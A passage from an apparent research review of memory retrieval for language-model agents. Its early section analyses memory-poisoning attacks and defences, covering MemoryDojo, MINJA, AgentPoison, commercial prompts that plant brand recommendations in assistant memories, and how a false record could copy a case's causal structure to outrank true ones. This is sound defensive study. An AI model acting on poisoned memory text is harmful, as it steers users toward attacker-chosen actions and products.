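| Graphiti | Graph of entities and relations | 33.4 | 7.8 | 30.6 | 9.3 |
| Letta | Layers of memory | 64.9 | 15.3 | 72.2 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 56.7 | 7.9 | 71.7 | 21.0 |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 86.2 | 20.4 | 92.8 | 29.8 |

Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of retrievals that led to action. With the standard text, this share was about a quarter for four of the systems and 14% for Mem0. Adapting the text raised this share more than it raised the retrieval rate. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, while the share that led to action rose from 24% to 64%. The other four systems showed the same pattern less strongly. These attackers had far more to gain from more persuasive text than from better rankings.

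The retrieval rates were high partly because the memories held little, with chains averaging fewer than nine sessions. Another test started with about 50 honest conversations in memory and drew tasks from all four areas. The agent followed the attacker's text in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, in smaller shares with A-MEM, Mem0 and Graphiti, and in none with Letta. The attack still worked at least once in 45% of the chains with Memora. Even at a low rate per task, an attacker gets many chances against an agent that runs every day.

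The texts adapted for GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on three other recent models. The ranking of the memory systems varied by model, but Graphiti always had the lowest share of affected tasks.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented attempts on deployed assistants are commercial. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were attached to buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

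All the companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools for building such buttons were freely available. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft did not measure how many recommendations changed or whether anyone was harmed. Its account of a finance chief who signs a bad contract after clicking such a button is hypothetical.

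These attempts show that people will try to plant false memories for profit. They provide little evidence about surface similarity, because the prompt came in through a link and didn't have to outrank anything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions incidents in which people misled Meta's customer-support agents, but presents them as examples of manipulation by false information, not of a poisoned memory.

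### Defences and their costs

If each user had a separate memory, an attacker could not poison another user's memory through ordinary questions without taking over that user's account. But users would no longer benefit from each other's records, a loss that Dong and colleagues did not measure. Separate memories would not have stopped the attack in MemoryDojo, because the agent read the attacker's text while working for the victim and saved it to the victim's memory.

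Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign each record it makes after a successful task, and that the search ignore any record without a valid signature. They did not test this. Signing should block records that someone else writes into the store, but in a MINJA attack the agent writes the faulty records itself and might sign them too.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares trust based on content with trust based on origin. When trust was based on content alone, a confident-sounding false record received high trust. The system resisted this attack when it capped a record's trust at that of its source and traced the source through any intermediate records. The cap would presumably also reduce the influence of true information from an unknown source.

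*Limits on the influence of one entry.* *Membrane* (2026) tests a guard that uses a memory of earlier safe and unsafe requests to help decide whether an agent should refuse a new one. The guard treats retrieved entries as advice it need not follow. One attacker could influence the memory only through feedback. When a fifth of the feedback was poisoned, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, and in a separate attack the share of harmless requests refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Another attacker knew the format of the entries and wrote directly to the store, but got no more than 2.5% of harmful requests through.

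These are the strongest results for any of the defences, but a guard can still work if it gives its memory little weight. An agent that gave retrieved procedures no authority would be safer from poisoning but would benefit less from its memory.

To keep one bad entry from deciding the answer, a system can answer from each retrieved entry separately and then look for a consensus. Chen and colleagues note that this fails if every retrieved entry is poisoned, as happened in most of their tests. MINJA also plants many similar records, which a simple vote would count as independent evidence. Consensus is more promising when many legitimate records match the query, but poisoning is already harder in that case.

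*Screening.* Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for malicious queries. They gave it either a narrow instruction that described the attack on the hospital agents or a general one about possible risks.

| Agent and data | Narrow: attacks caught | General: attacks caught | General: honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Hospital, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
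| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The narrow instruction worked only on the attack it described. The general one missed most attacks on the shopping and question-answering agents and flagged two thirds of the honest queries about one hospital dataset. Filtering by embedding was no better because the malicious and honest records overlapped, as expected when an attack depends on resembling honest queries.

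Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score based on a language model's assessment and several automatic checks. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the legitimate ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. No threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the legitimate ones it accepted, because they all had the same score.

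Few of these defences have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. Membrane's test with its second attacker comes closest. MemoryDojo's adaptive attacker tailored texts to each memory system, but Yang and colleagues leave testing defences to later work. AgentPoison still caused the harmful outcome in 47% to 62% of tests against two general-purpose filters, one that blocks unnatural text and one that rephrases the query.

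*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit a defence that writes its own rules after seeing a successful attack. The attacker can stage an attack that leads the defence to adopt a rule that keeps blocking legitimate work. The rule may still stop the original attack, so a test of security alone would not reveal the problem.

### Would matching structure keep poisoned entries out?

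Matching structure should keep out poisoned entries that share only wording with the query, just as MAC/FAC's second stage could reject the drain case.

But the attacker can copy the town's causal chain as well as its nouns. A false record could say that rain raised a river, the river flooded a town, and some useless measure saved it. This record would match the target in both surface and structure, so it would rank above the true bank case, and the useless measure would carry over as a candidate inference. Alignment tests only whether two descriptions correspond, so it would not reveal that the record is false. Language models have made it easy to copy a structure. Gemini 3 Flash did so when it wrote the disguised problems for MathNet.

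Structural search might even let an attacker affect more kinds of tasks. In MemoryDojo, poisoned text had less effect on tasks outside its own area, partly because the agent retrieved it less often there. A search designed to find analogues in other fields would weaken that protection, and an agent could retrieve the same false record about a chain of causes for tasks about floods and tasks about bank failures.

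All of this is inference from how the methods work. The nearest experimental evidence is Graphiti's low rate of affected tasks, but Graphiti does not match structures in Gentner's sense. It stores whole episodes and returns short statements about how entities are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored episode contained the attacker's full text, but the returned statements left it out. Graphiti seems to protect the agent by omitting some of what it stores, and this did not obviously hurt the agent's work. With the standard text, the agent completed 80% of its tasks with Graphiti, more than with any of the other four systems.

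Using a language model to judge structure adds another risk, because the model has to read the attacker's text, which could mislead it. Gemini gave perfect trust scores to poisoned records when screening them, though it was judging trustworthiness, not structure. In the tests of *Membrane*, a component that reviewed retrieved entries removed only 33% to 44% of the poisoned ones. The risk would remain if a language model turned each case into a graph and an ordinary program compared the graphs, because the model would still read the attacker's text.

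A check is harder to fool if it relies on something the attacker did not write. For example, Sunil and colleagues suggest that before a system stores a claim that a patient's data has moved, it should check the claim against a protected database.

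## Can search be designed to match structure?

Designers can make a search more sensitive to structure, and several tests suggest that doing so helps. The methods with the best evidence put the structure into words or labels that a fast search can match, rather than comparing how the parts of two cases fit together.

The four main approaches change different parts of the system.

| Approach | What it changes | Main extra cost |
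|---|---|---|
| Abstract descriptions | The text that the system embeds | A language-model call for each stored case |
| A score for structure | The formula that ranks the cases | Consistent labels for every case and query |
| Training on reasoning | The embedding model | New training data, then new embeddings for the whole store |
| Graphs | The way the store represents its contents | Extracting entities, steps or relations from each text |

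### Rewriting cases before indexing them

If object names attract a search to the wrong cases, one remedy is to remove the names. Kohar and Krishnan had GPT-5 rewrite each of their 78 household trajectories as a procedure with no specific objects. In one summary, the agent finds a heating appliance, heats "the item", then finds cold storage and puts the item there. They embedded these summaries with MiniLM, the same small model they used for the full descriptions.

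On tasks with familiar objects, the summaries scored 0.754, just below the other five methods. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, they scored 0.671, while the next best method, which embedded the summary together with the full description, scored 0.592. That combined method had the highest score on familiar objects (0.844) but lost most of the summary's advantage on unfamiliar ones, presumably because the full description reintroduced the object names.

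The store's coverage is uneven, so the ranking of the methods on unfamiliar tasks is more informative than the size of each method's drop. That ranking still rests on 18 queries, and GPT-5 both wrote the summaries and judged the results, so the summaries may have fit its own criteria for similar procedures. With 18 queries, the share of searches with a relevant first result should be a multiple of 1/18, but 8 of the 12 published shares aren't. Kohar and Krishnan may have averaged several rounds of judging, or the table may contain errors.

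They did not try the summaries on their larger store of 336 trajectories, because writing that many was too expensive. A working system would call a language model once for each case it saves, and searching would take no longer than before.

A useful summary has to describe how the causes connect, as well as leave out the nouns. In the flood example, removing the nouns alone would leave the drain case and the bank case tied, as the schema with two causes and no nouns did. If the summary describes the bank case as "one event causes a second, which causes a third" and the drain case as "one event has two separate effects", the embedding model receives different wording for each. The structure is then part of the surface text, much as it is for an expert who knows the technical term for a pattern.

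A summary can also omit the detail that determines the solution. "Change the item's temperature" describes both heating and cooling. "Find when a sum of square roots satisfies an inequality" fits both the contest problem from MathNet and its near-miss with the inequality reversed.

The agent may also need the deleted details. Liang and colleagues argue that detailed memories fit old environments too closely, while very abstract ones give too little guidance. Their system trains a small language model to rewrite trajectories at several levels of abstraction, rewarding versions that help an agent finish later tasks. In ALFWorld rooms new to the agent, a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 66.4% of tasks with no memory and 90.3% with these rewritten memories. It succeeded on 83.6% with memories from an untrained rewriter, so most of the gain did not depend on the training.

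Liang and colleagues also gave an agent memories from ALFWorld while it worked in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects. Detailed memories lowered its success rate from 16.67% to 13.54%, and more abstract ones raised it to 17.71%. These percentages fit a test of 96 tasks, which would mean three fewer successes with the detailed memories and one more with the abstract ones. The direction is plausible, but the gain is too small to show that the abstract memories helped. In ScienceWorld, the researchers stored only lessons from failed attempts, because summaries of successful ones often made the agent perform worse.

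These experiments test how abstraction affects the guidance an agent receives, but not how it affects the search, which finds past cases by comparing the characters in their task descriptions. A designer can separate search from guidance by searching abstract descriptions, which leave out the misleading nouns, and then giving the agent the full case with its details.

### Giving structure its own part of the score

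A summary leaves it to the embedding model to notice which words describe the procedure. STRATA, the memory system that Zhu and colleagues built, makes the distinction explicit. Each entry has tags for its application, its operation and its object, such as Gmail, delete and email threads. The system converts each new task into the same kinds of tag and scores every entry as follows:

score = 0.40 × content cosine + 0.25 × goal cosine + 0.30 × tag overlap + 0.05 × word overlap

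The content cosine compares the task with a description of what the entry does, and the goal cosine compares it with a description of when to use the entry. Tag overlap is the number of tags that the task and the entry share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. If no entry scores at least 0.35, the agent receives no memory.

Suppose the new task is to heat tin, and all the tasks come from the same simulation and so share an application tag.

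| Stored procedure | Shared tags | Different tags in all | Tag overlap | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat tin | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 0.30 |
| Cool tin | 2 | 4 | 2/4 | 0.15 |
| Heat lead | 2 | 4 | 2/4 | 0.15 |

The tags put an exact match well ahead, but they don't separate the near-miss from the analogue. "Cool tin" shares the object and "heat lead" shares the operation, so the formula gives them the same score. (Without an application tag, they would still tie, with an overlap of 1/3 each.) The ranking then depends on the embeddings, and if those favour shared objects, "cool tin" will rank higher.

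Counting the operation twice would break the tie. The overlap would be 3/5 for "heat lead", which adds 0.18, and 2/6 for "cool tin", which adds 0.10. Zhu and colleagues did not test this change. Instead, they added *contrast links*, which connect entries with opposite operations, whether or not the objects match. If the search returns "cool tin", the system follows the link to "heat lead" and shows the agent both, with a warning not to confuse them. The link doesn't correct the ranking, but it gives the agent a procedure that works in the right direction.

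In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the researchers removed the components one at a time to measure what each contributed. They also tried placing the contrast links by hand instead of by rule.

| Version of STRATA | AppWorld, smaller set | AppWorld, larger set | WebArena | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.7 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 72.9 |
| No tags | 55.0 | 38.8 | 35.7 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 59.8 |
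| No contrast links | 69.7 | 50.1 | 43.8 | 89.5 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
| Links placed by hand | 71.2 | 51.1 | 44.9 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 70.5 |

Removing the tags lowered the average by 13.1 points, more than removing any other component. Worse ranking probably explains only part of the drop. STRATA uses the same kind of score to decide whether a procedure is new, which procedures belong together and which to delete, so a worse score also produces a worse store.

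A second test dropped one term of the formula at a time and used a slightly different scoring method for AppWorld. Dropping the tags lowered the score by 14.4 points, while dropping the content cosine lowered it by only 3.3. Dropping word overlap lowered it by 3.7, although word overlap has an eighth of the content cosine's weight. Differences of three or four points are too small to support firm conclusions here, but the effect of the tags is far larger.

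Removing the contrast links lowered the average score by 6.5 points, mostly because of drops on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. WebArena fell by 1.8 points, or about 15 of its 812 tasks, but its memory contained only two contrast links, so that drop is more likely due to ordinary variation between runs.

The largest gain, on ScienceWorld, is also the least certain. Contrast links raised the score from 78.7 to 96.7, but the benchmark has 23 tasks, and scores can go as low as −100. Two tasks moving from −100 to 100 would account for 17.4 of the 18 points. The final ScienceWorld memory also held only four procedures and six contrast links. Four procedures make six pairs, so if each link joins two procedures, every pair carried a warning, or half did if links were counted in both directions. The agent may simply have benefited from frequent warnings to be careful. Attaching the same warnings to randomly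 chosen procedures would test that.

The evidence from ALFWorld is somewhat better, because the gain of 9.1 points amounts to about 12 of its 134 tasks. But on the heating tasks, where opposites matter most, STRATA scored 96.7, slightly below two competing memory systems that have no contrast links and scored 97.1. The links may repair a weakness that comes from storing concrete procedures and that other designs can avoid without such links.

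The rule for creating links depends on a hand-written list of two pairs of opposites, heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither pair seems to fit the task of finding a living thing, on which the agent Hermes failed badly. The list also wouldn't catch the confusion between deleting emails and counting them. All the results come from one family of models, and the method works only if the model acts on the warning.

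STRATA adds little running time. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an agent using it took 58.7 seconds per task, compared with 52.4 seconds with no memory, and read about twice as much text. A flat list of task summaries took slightly longer than STRATA and required more reading. Keeping the tags consistent is a harder problem. Tags match only if they are identical, so a procedure tagged "warm" would not match on operation when the task is to "heat" something.

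### How an idea works and how someone builds it

*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares design ideas, such as ways to wash clothes with less water, without requiring identical tags. A language model splits each idea into purposes, mechanisms and implementations, and marks the main purpose and mechanism as core. The method embeds these components separately and groups similar ones into shared concepts, so two differently worded mechanisms can match. In the final score, purposes have a weight of 0.2, mechanisms 0.4 and implementations 0.3. The remaining 0.1 depends on whether the two ideas connect the same concepts.

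Separating mechanism from implementation matters because two methods can share one but not the other. Two washing methods both use microbubbles, but in one the bubbles stick to dirt and float it away, while in the other ultrasound makes them vibrate and knock the dirt loose. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with very hot pressurised water use different fluids but share a mechanism.

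Twelve engineers, three for each of four design problems, judged which of two variants was more like an original idea. StructSim agreed with the majority in 87.1% of 233 comparisons, and the best embedding method agreed in 56.2%. The breakdown complicates this apparently strong evidence that explicit structure beats embeddings. The table covers the 212 comparisons in which the engineers chose the variant the researchers had designed to be closer.

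| What distinguished the two variants | Comparisons | StructSim | Best embedding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared the core mechanism, the other a supporting part | 33 | 97.0% | 78.8% |
| One shared the core mechanism, the other the implementation | 31 | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| Only one shared the core mechanism; neither shared the implementation | 36 | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| Both shared the core mechanism; one also shared a supporting part | 37 | 81.1% | 13.5% |
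| Both shared the core mechanism; one also shared the implementation | 35 | 68.6% | 14.3% |
| One shared both mechanism and implementation, the other neither | 40 | 85.0% | 60.0% |

The first two rows are the real test of surface against structure, and the embeddings did fairly well there, with 51 right answers out of 64 to StructSim's 61. StructSim got 62 more comparisons right overall, but 44 of those came from the rows where both variants shared the core mechanism. The embeddings scored about 14% in those rows, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests some regularity in the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the variants and may have reworded the closest ones most heavily.

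StructSim needs one language-model call per idea, and comparing ideas then takes only simple arithmetic. However, Yang and colleagues tested it as a measure of similarity, not for search. It would also need new categories for cases that aren't designs, such as floods, which have no purpose or implementation.

### Training on relevance that takes reasoning

Designers can use tags and summaries to compensate for an embedding model's limits without changing the model. They can also retrain it on pairs of texts related by something deeper than a shared topic.

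*ReasonIR* (2025) attributes the weakness of earlier models partly to their training data, which paired short factual questions with texts that answered them directly. Its model, ReasonIR-8B, was trained on a mix of public data and synthetic examples made for reasoning tasks.

*RaDeR* (2025) draws its examples from attempts to solve mathematical problems:

1. A language model builds a tree of partial solutions to a problem whose answer the researchers already know.
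2. At any step, it can search a collection of theorems.
3. It judges whether a retrieved theorem is relevant to the solution so far, and summarises the theorem if it is.
4. The known answer shows which branches succeeded and steers the search towards them.

In effect, a theorem counts as relevant because it helped solve the problem, whether or not it resembles the question. People look for analogues for much the same reason, to help them solve a problem.

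The usual test for such models is *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,384 queries in 12 data sets. Seven of the sets use questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In these sets, a passage counts as relevant if a good answer linked to it and annotators agreed that it helps. For example, one person asks whether they can water their plants with the water that has collected under the pots. A relevant passage explains that soluble salts build up in soil and damage roots, but doesn't mention pots or reuse. The annotators also added web pages that are on the same topic as a question but don't help answer it.

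Only three of the 12 sets test whether a search can find analogous solved problems. In one, the queries are programming problems from the website LeetCode, and the correct results are problems that need a similar algorithm. In another, the correct results are olympiad problems that use the same technique, and in the third, they are problems that use the same theorem. These three sets contain 447 of the 1,384 queries and make up a quarter of the average score.

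The table compares older and newer models on these three sets, with each model given the original query. The scores come from Su and colleagues and from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), which collected later results. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right texts rank nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Search method | Same algorithm | Same olympiad technique | Same theorem | Average of all 12 sets |
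|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 24.4 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI's larger embedding model | 23.6 | 8.5 | 23.5 | 17.9 |
| gte-Qwen1.5-7B, best in 2024 | 25.5 | 14.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 35.0 | 14.7 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| RaDeR | 37.3 | 10.2 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| DIVER-Retriever | 37.6 | 10.7 | 38.4 | 28.9 |

Training retrievers for reasoning has improved the search for problems that share an algorithm or theorem by about 10 points or more. It has not clearly helped with olympiad techniques, where DIVER-Retriever scores lower than the best model of 2024. Contest writers deliberately vary the wording of these problems. The labels may also be partly responsible, because a problem can be useful without sharing the named technique, and two problems that share it may need different ideas.

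There is reason to be cautious about the programming scores too, but for the opposite reason. Word matching did as well as OpenAI's model on that test, so some of the problems that LeetCode lists as similar probably share vocabulary as well as an algorithm. ReasonIR-8B's poor result in the test of combined biases also showed that training a retriever for reasoning does not remove its bias toward surface features.

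A system can also turn structure into wording when the query arrives, by reasoning about the query and rewriting it. Su and colleagues had a language model identify the essential problem, work out what a relevant text should contain and draft an answer, then used all of this as the query. With reasoning from GPT-4, the score for word matching on their leaderboard rose from 14.5 to 27.0, above every embedding model they had tested. The same reasoning raised gte-Qwen1.5-7B only from 22.5 to 24.8. Word matching probably gained more because the language model supplies the words that the right texts use. For the plant question, it can mention salts, and a word search can then find texts that mention them too.

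Rewriting requires a language-model call for every search, and it can mislead. The developers' page for *INF X Retriever* warns that when a model doesn't know the subject, its hypothetical answer can steer the search towards the wrong material. For example, a model that mistakes a flood's cause would search for the wrong kind of case.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) reports the best recent score for a system that starts from the original queries, 34.7. Its retrieval model can generate its own reasoning before it searches. DIVER-Retriever scored 32.1 in the same comparison when GPT-4 expanded its queries. The new system's lead was largest on the mathematical sets, which is encouraging for retrieving analogues. Complete pipelines that rewrite the query and then rerank the results score higher. The highest score on the leaderboard was 40.3 in June 2025, and later pipelines have passed 46.

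Progress on BRIGHT may soon be a poorer measure of how well systems retrieve analogues. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) introduces a successor, BRIGHT-Pro, that uses only the StackExchange questions. It leaves out the programming and theorem sets because they rely heavily on specialised syntax or formal logic.

Better retrieval also has a limited effect on the final answer. Su and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the StackExchange questions with different search results. Its answers scored 77.7 with no passages, 79.6 with passages from the best search and 81.8 with the passages annotators had marked as relevant. Such a strong model had evidently learned much of the material already.

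Once trained, the model takes about as much compute per search as any other embedding model of its size. Switching to it requires re-embedding the whole store.

### Graphs that link and graphs that align

Graphs seem a natural way to represent structure because they record which things connect and how. But most graph-based search uses these connections to move from one text to another, not to compare two cases.

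GraphRAG and HippoRAG are well-known systems that link information across documents. In both, a language model extracts entities, such as people and places, and the relations between them. The system merges mentions of the same entity into one node. GraphRAG then summarises groups of closely connected nodes, while HippoRAG starts from the entities in the query and follows links outward to find related passages. These links help with questions whose answer is spread across several documents.

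Searching a graph that links cases by shared entities does not help find the bank case for the flooded town's problem. The town's problem and the drain case both mention rain, a river and a town, so the graph connects them through three shared nodes. The bank case shares no entities with the town's problem. The search therefore leads to the drain case, a near-miss, for the same reason that word matching does.

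Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) point out in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that a graph of entities can record that a pickaxe is made of iron, but may not record that an agent must make the pickaxe before mining diamonds. They argue for graphs in which each node is a goal and each link is a prerequisite. In the computer game Minecraft, a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, diamonds require an iron pickaxe, and so on down to actions that need no preparation. A language model built such a graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files.

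Goal graphs represent procedures well, but the system still finds the relevant part of the graph by embedding similarity, so the graph's structure guides the agent only after the search. Building the graph is also a weak point. Leung and colleagues note that a model prone to mistakes about the order of steps has to write the graph meant to correct them, so they recommend treating the graph as a hypothesis.

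Comparing two graphs does not necessarily match their structure either. Suppose a program divides the number of links two cases share by the number of distinct links across both. The target has the links rain–river and river–town. The drain case has rain–river and rain–town, so it shares one of three distinct links with the target, while the bank case shares none.

| Comparison with the target | Drain case | Bank case |
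|---|---|---|
| Share of links with the same two ends | 1/3 | 0 |
| Links that a consistent pairing can match | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Counting shared links favours the near-miss because it requires the same objects at both ends of each link. Gentner's alignment does not require the same objects, so it favours the analogue. StructSim's term for connections also counts shared links, but treats similar concepts as the same. STRATA stores its memory as a graph, but ranks entries by embeddings, tags and words. The structure-mapping engine in MAC/FAC performs Gentner's alignment, but StructSim and STRATA do not.

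Structural alignment is now fast enough to compare a new task with everything in a small memory. STRATA's store for WebArena, for example, condensed 812 tasks into 112 procedures. In the early 1990s, the structure-mapping engine averaged four seconds per comparison. At that speed, aligning a new task with all 112 procedures would have taken about seven and a half minutes, assuming descriptions of similar size. A modern processor would need a small fraction of that time, so the system could do without a fast filter that might drop the analogue.

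Describing the cases is harder. A language model can now write the kind of description that Forbus and colleagues wrote by hand, but the alignment may fail if the model writes "raise" in one case and "swell" in another. The alignment will also succeed for the wrong case if the model describes the drain case as a chain.

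## Can a system check a retrieved case before relying on it?

A system can check a retrieved case before relying on it, and a good check catches many near-misses. Language models that read a query together with the candidate cases pick one that uses the right method far more often than embedding search does. Other checks can repair a case that is relevant but out of date. Deciding that no case fits is harder, and similarity scores are a poor basis for that decision.

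### Reading the query and the candidates together

A reranker reorders the first results of a search. A language model used as a reranker reads the query beside each candidate, so it can compare the methods they need. But like the second stage of MAC/FAC, it can only choose among cases that the first stage retrieved.

Rashid and Kellis tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as rerankers, or judges. Each judge received a query and the first ten results of an embedding search. The researchers told it that exactly one candidate relied on the same technique as the query, instructed it to ignore shared wording, and asked for that candidate's number. Their program then moved the chosen candidate to first place.

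They scored each judge with the same measure as the word-overlap control:

share of the recoverable gap = (Hit@1 after − Hit@1 before) ÷ (Hit@10 − Hit@1 before)

For the 500 mathematical queries with easy disguises, embedding search with the Gemini model put the right answer first for 61 queries and in the first ten for 488, so a judge could correct at most 427. With Haiku as the judge, the right answer came first for 309 queries. That is an increase of 248, or 58% of the possible gain.

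A check can close a large share of the gap between retrieving the right answer and ranking it first, yet still get few queries right. With the Qwen embedding model and hard disguises, the right answer was in the first ten results for only 105 of 500 queries. Gemini closed 41% of the gap, which put the right answer first for 43 queries.

The table gives the range of shares across the embedding models. In the household tasks, a correct answer had to involve a different object.

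| Judge | Mathematics, easy disguise | Mathematics, hard disguise | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 21–35% | 41–44% | 43–59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10–12% | 10–18% | 69–76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58–63% | 5–7% | 44–48% |

Every judge did better than the embedding search in every setting, but the judges' ranking varied between settings. GLM was the weakest judge on easy disguises and the strongest on household tasks.

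The scoring makes the judges look more erratic than they were. In mathematics, the easy and hard tests used the same queries and candidates, but each counted a different disguised equivalent of the query as correct. Picking the easy equivalent was therefore marked right on the easy test and wrong on the hard one. With the Gemini embedding model, Haiku picked the easy equivalent for 61.8% of queries and the hard one for 3.0%, so it chose a true equivalent at least 64.8% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the embedding search alone.

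The same point helps explain a surprising result about step-by-step reasoning. When Rashid and Kellis asked Gemini to reason before answering, its share roughly doubled on easy disguises, to 44.7% and 55.4% with the two embedding models, but fell by about half on hard disguises, to 22.7% and 26.7%. They suggest that reasoning draws Gemini towards the most recognisable version of the problem, and in some cases Gemini described its choice as "a direct restatement". If so, Gemini was often replacing one true equivalent with another, and its judgement may not have got worse.

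Reasoning made GLM run out of space before finishing 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but the program still extracted valid-looking answers from them. Rashid and Kellis noticed this and discarded the results. A working system that only checked for a number between 1 and 10 would have accepted them.

In the household tasks, most of the results still counted as errors after the judges' reranking had the right procedure and the same object as the query, which would suit an agent well. With the Qwen embedding model, the first result had the wrong procedure for 29 of 118 queries before reranking, compared with 7 after reranking by GLM and about 11 with each of the other two judges. This is the most encouraging result in the study for an agent about to act, and the reranking requires one extra language-model call per search.

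### Recognising famous problems

Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from memory. A judge that has seen a famous problem and its solution in training can recognise a disguised version without comparing methods. Rashid and Kellis checked for this by comparing the judges' results on hard disguises between 57 queries from three well-known olympiads and the other 443.

With Gemini as both the judge and the embedding model, the result was 19.8 percentage points better on the famous problems, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 33.2. The other five combinations also did better on the famous problems, by 1.4 to 8.1 points, but any of those differences could be due to chance. Famous problems may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being stated more clearly.

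The judges also improved results on the less famous problems, and they sometimes correctly identified a technique in their written reasoning, such as tracking a remainder after division by 9, so recognizing famous problems can't fully explain the improvement. But a company's private records contain no famous cases, so a judge might help less there than on olympiad problems.

### Coding agents that did better without reranking

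A better match doesn't always lead to a better result. Kim and colleagues gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming task and compared three ways of selecting and preparing them. The agent first wrote a plan of four or five sentences, which served as the search query. The first method, plain embedding search, returned the three general insights closest to the plan. The second, reranking, retrieved 20 insights and used a language model to pick the three most helpful. The third, rewriting, used a language model to adapt the retrieved insights to the new task.

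The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Method | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | ReplicationBench (scientific code) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 91.0 | 73.0 | 11.1 | 58.4 |
| Reranking | 92.0 | 73.0 | 14.4 | 59.8 |
| Rewriting | 92.0 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 60.8 |
| Plain embedding search | 93.0 | 77.0 | 18.9 | 63.0 |

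Plain search solved about 187 of 290 tasks across the three benchmarks, and reranking solved about 178. The first two benchmarks had 100 tasks each, and the scores on the third are consistent with a set of 90. A difference of nine tasks could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that reranking failed to help than that it did harm.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent's needs are hard to anticipate in a task with many steps. That could explain why reranking brought no benefit, but not why it would do worse than embedding search, which also chose once, at the start, using the same plan.

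Another of their findings suggests a different explanation. On tasks that the agent solved only with memory, they found that most of the benefit came from general working habits, such as making small edits and testing each one. Knowledge of particular algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. A model choosing the most helpful insights for one task may favour those about the task's subject and drop the general habits. Comparing the insights that each method selected would show whether this happened.

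### Waiting until the agent needs a case

If the obstacle is what an agent will need later, a system could hold back some of its memory until the agent needs it. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on 99 software bugs, with a store of 300 past repairs. A language model condensed each past repair into a document of about 270 tokens, arranged by stage: locating the bug, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix.

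The agent reads the best-matching document at the start and keeps it throughout. REM holds back the actual edits from the old repair until one of the agent's own tests fails, then shows them for one turn and removes them so that another bug's solution doesn't keep influencing the agent.

The researchers ran each version three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cost column weights each kind of token by its relative price.

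| What the agent received | Bugs fixed | Cost per task (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.9% | 452 |
| Document only | 26.9% | 374 |
| Document, plus old edits when it first changed the code | 25.3% | 423 |
| Document, plus old edits after a failed test, kept | 24.9% | 353 |
| Document, plus old edits after a failed test, then removed (REM) | 27.6% | 374 |

REM fixed 82 bugs in 297 attempts, compared with 74 for the agent without memory. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Waiting for a failed test and removing the edits afterwards both appeared to help, but neither effect was statistically significant. The 17% reduction in cost is better established than the improvement in success rate.

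These results do little to support the idea that later needs are the main obstacle. The document alone did almost as well as the full system, and the search retrieved it before the agent took its first step.

Choosing the right case was not enough either. In one version of REM, reranking matched 68.7% of tasks with the case that the benchmark labels as related, up from 62.6%. But when the researchers supplied the labelled case themselves, the agent fixed 23 bugs with a prose summary of it, 24 with the full record and 26 with a structured document. It fixed 23 in the matching run with no memory. These are single runs, so they only hint that the form of a case matters as well as its relevance.

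### Repairing a case and testing whether it still holds

A retrieved case may need changes before an agent can use it safely. One of Kim and colleagues' agents applied a pattern for writing files in R to a C++ project and replaced existing files without checking their structure.

Li and colleagues, who had traced the failures of household agents to outdated command formats, built a repair step called MATE. It sits between the search and the agent, and follows fixed rules instead of calling a language model:

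1. It deletes the old instructions at the top of each retrieved trajectory.
2. It divides the trajectory into steps, each with the situation, the action and its result.
3. It looks up each action in a table of old and new command formats, and rewrites only exact matches.
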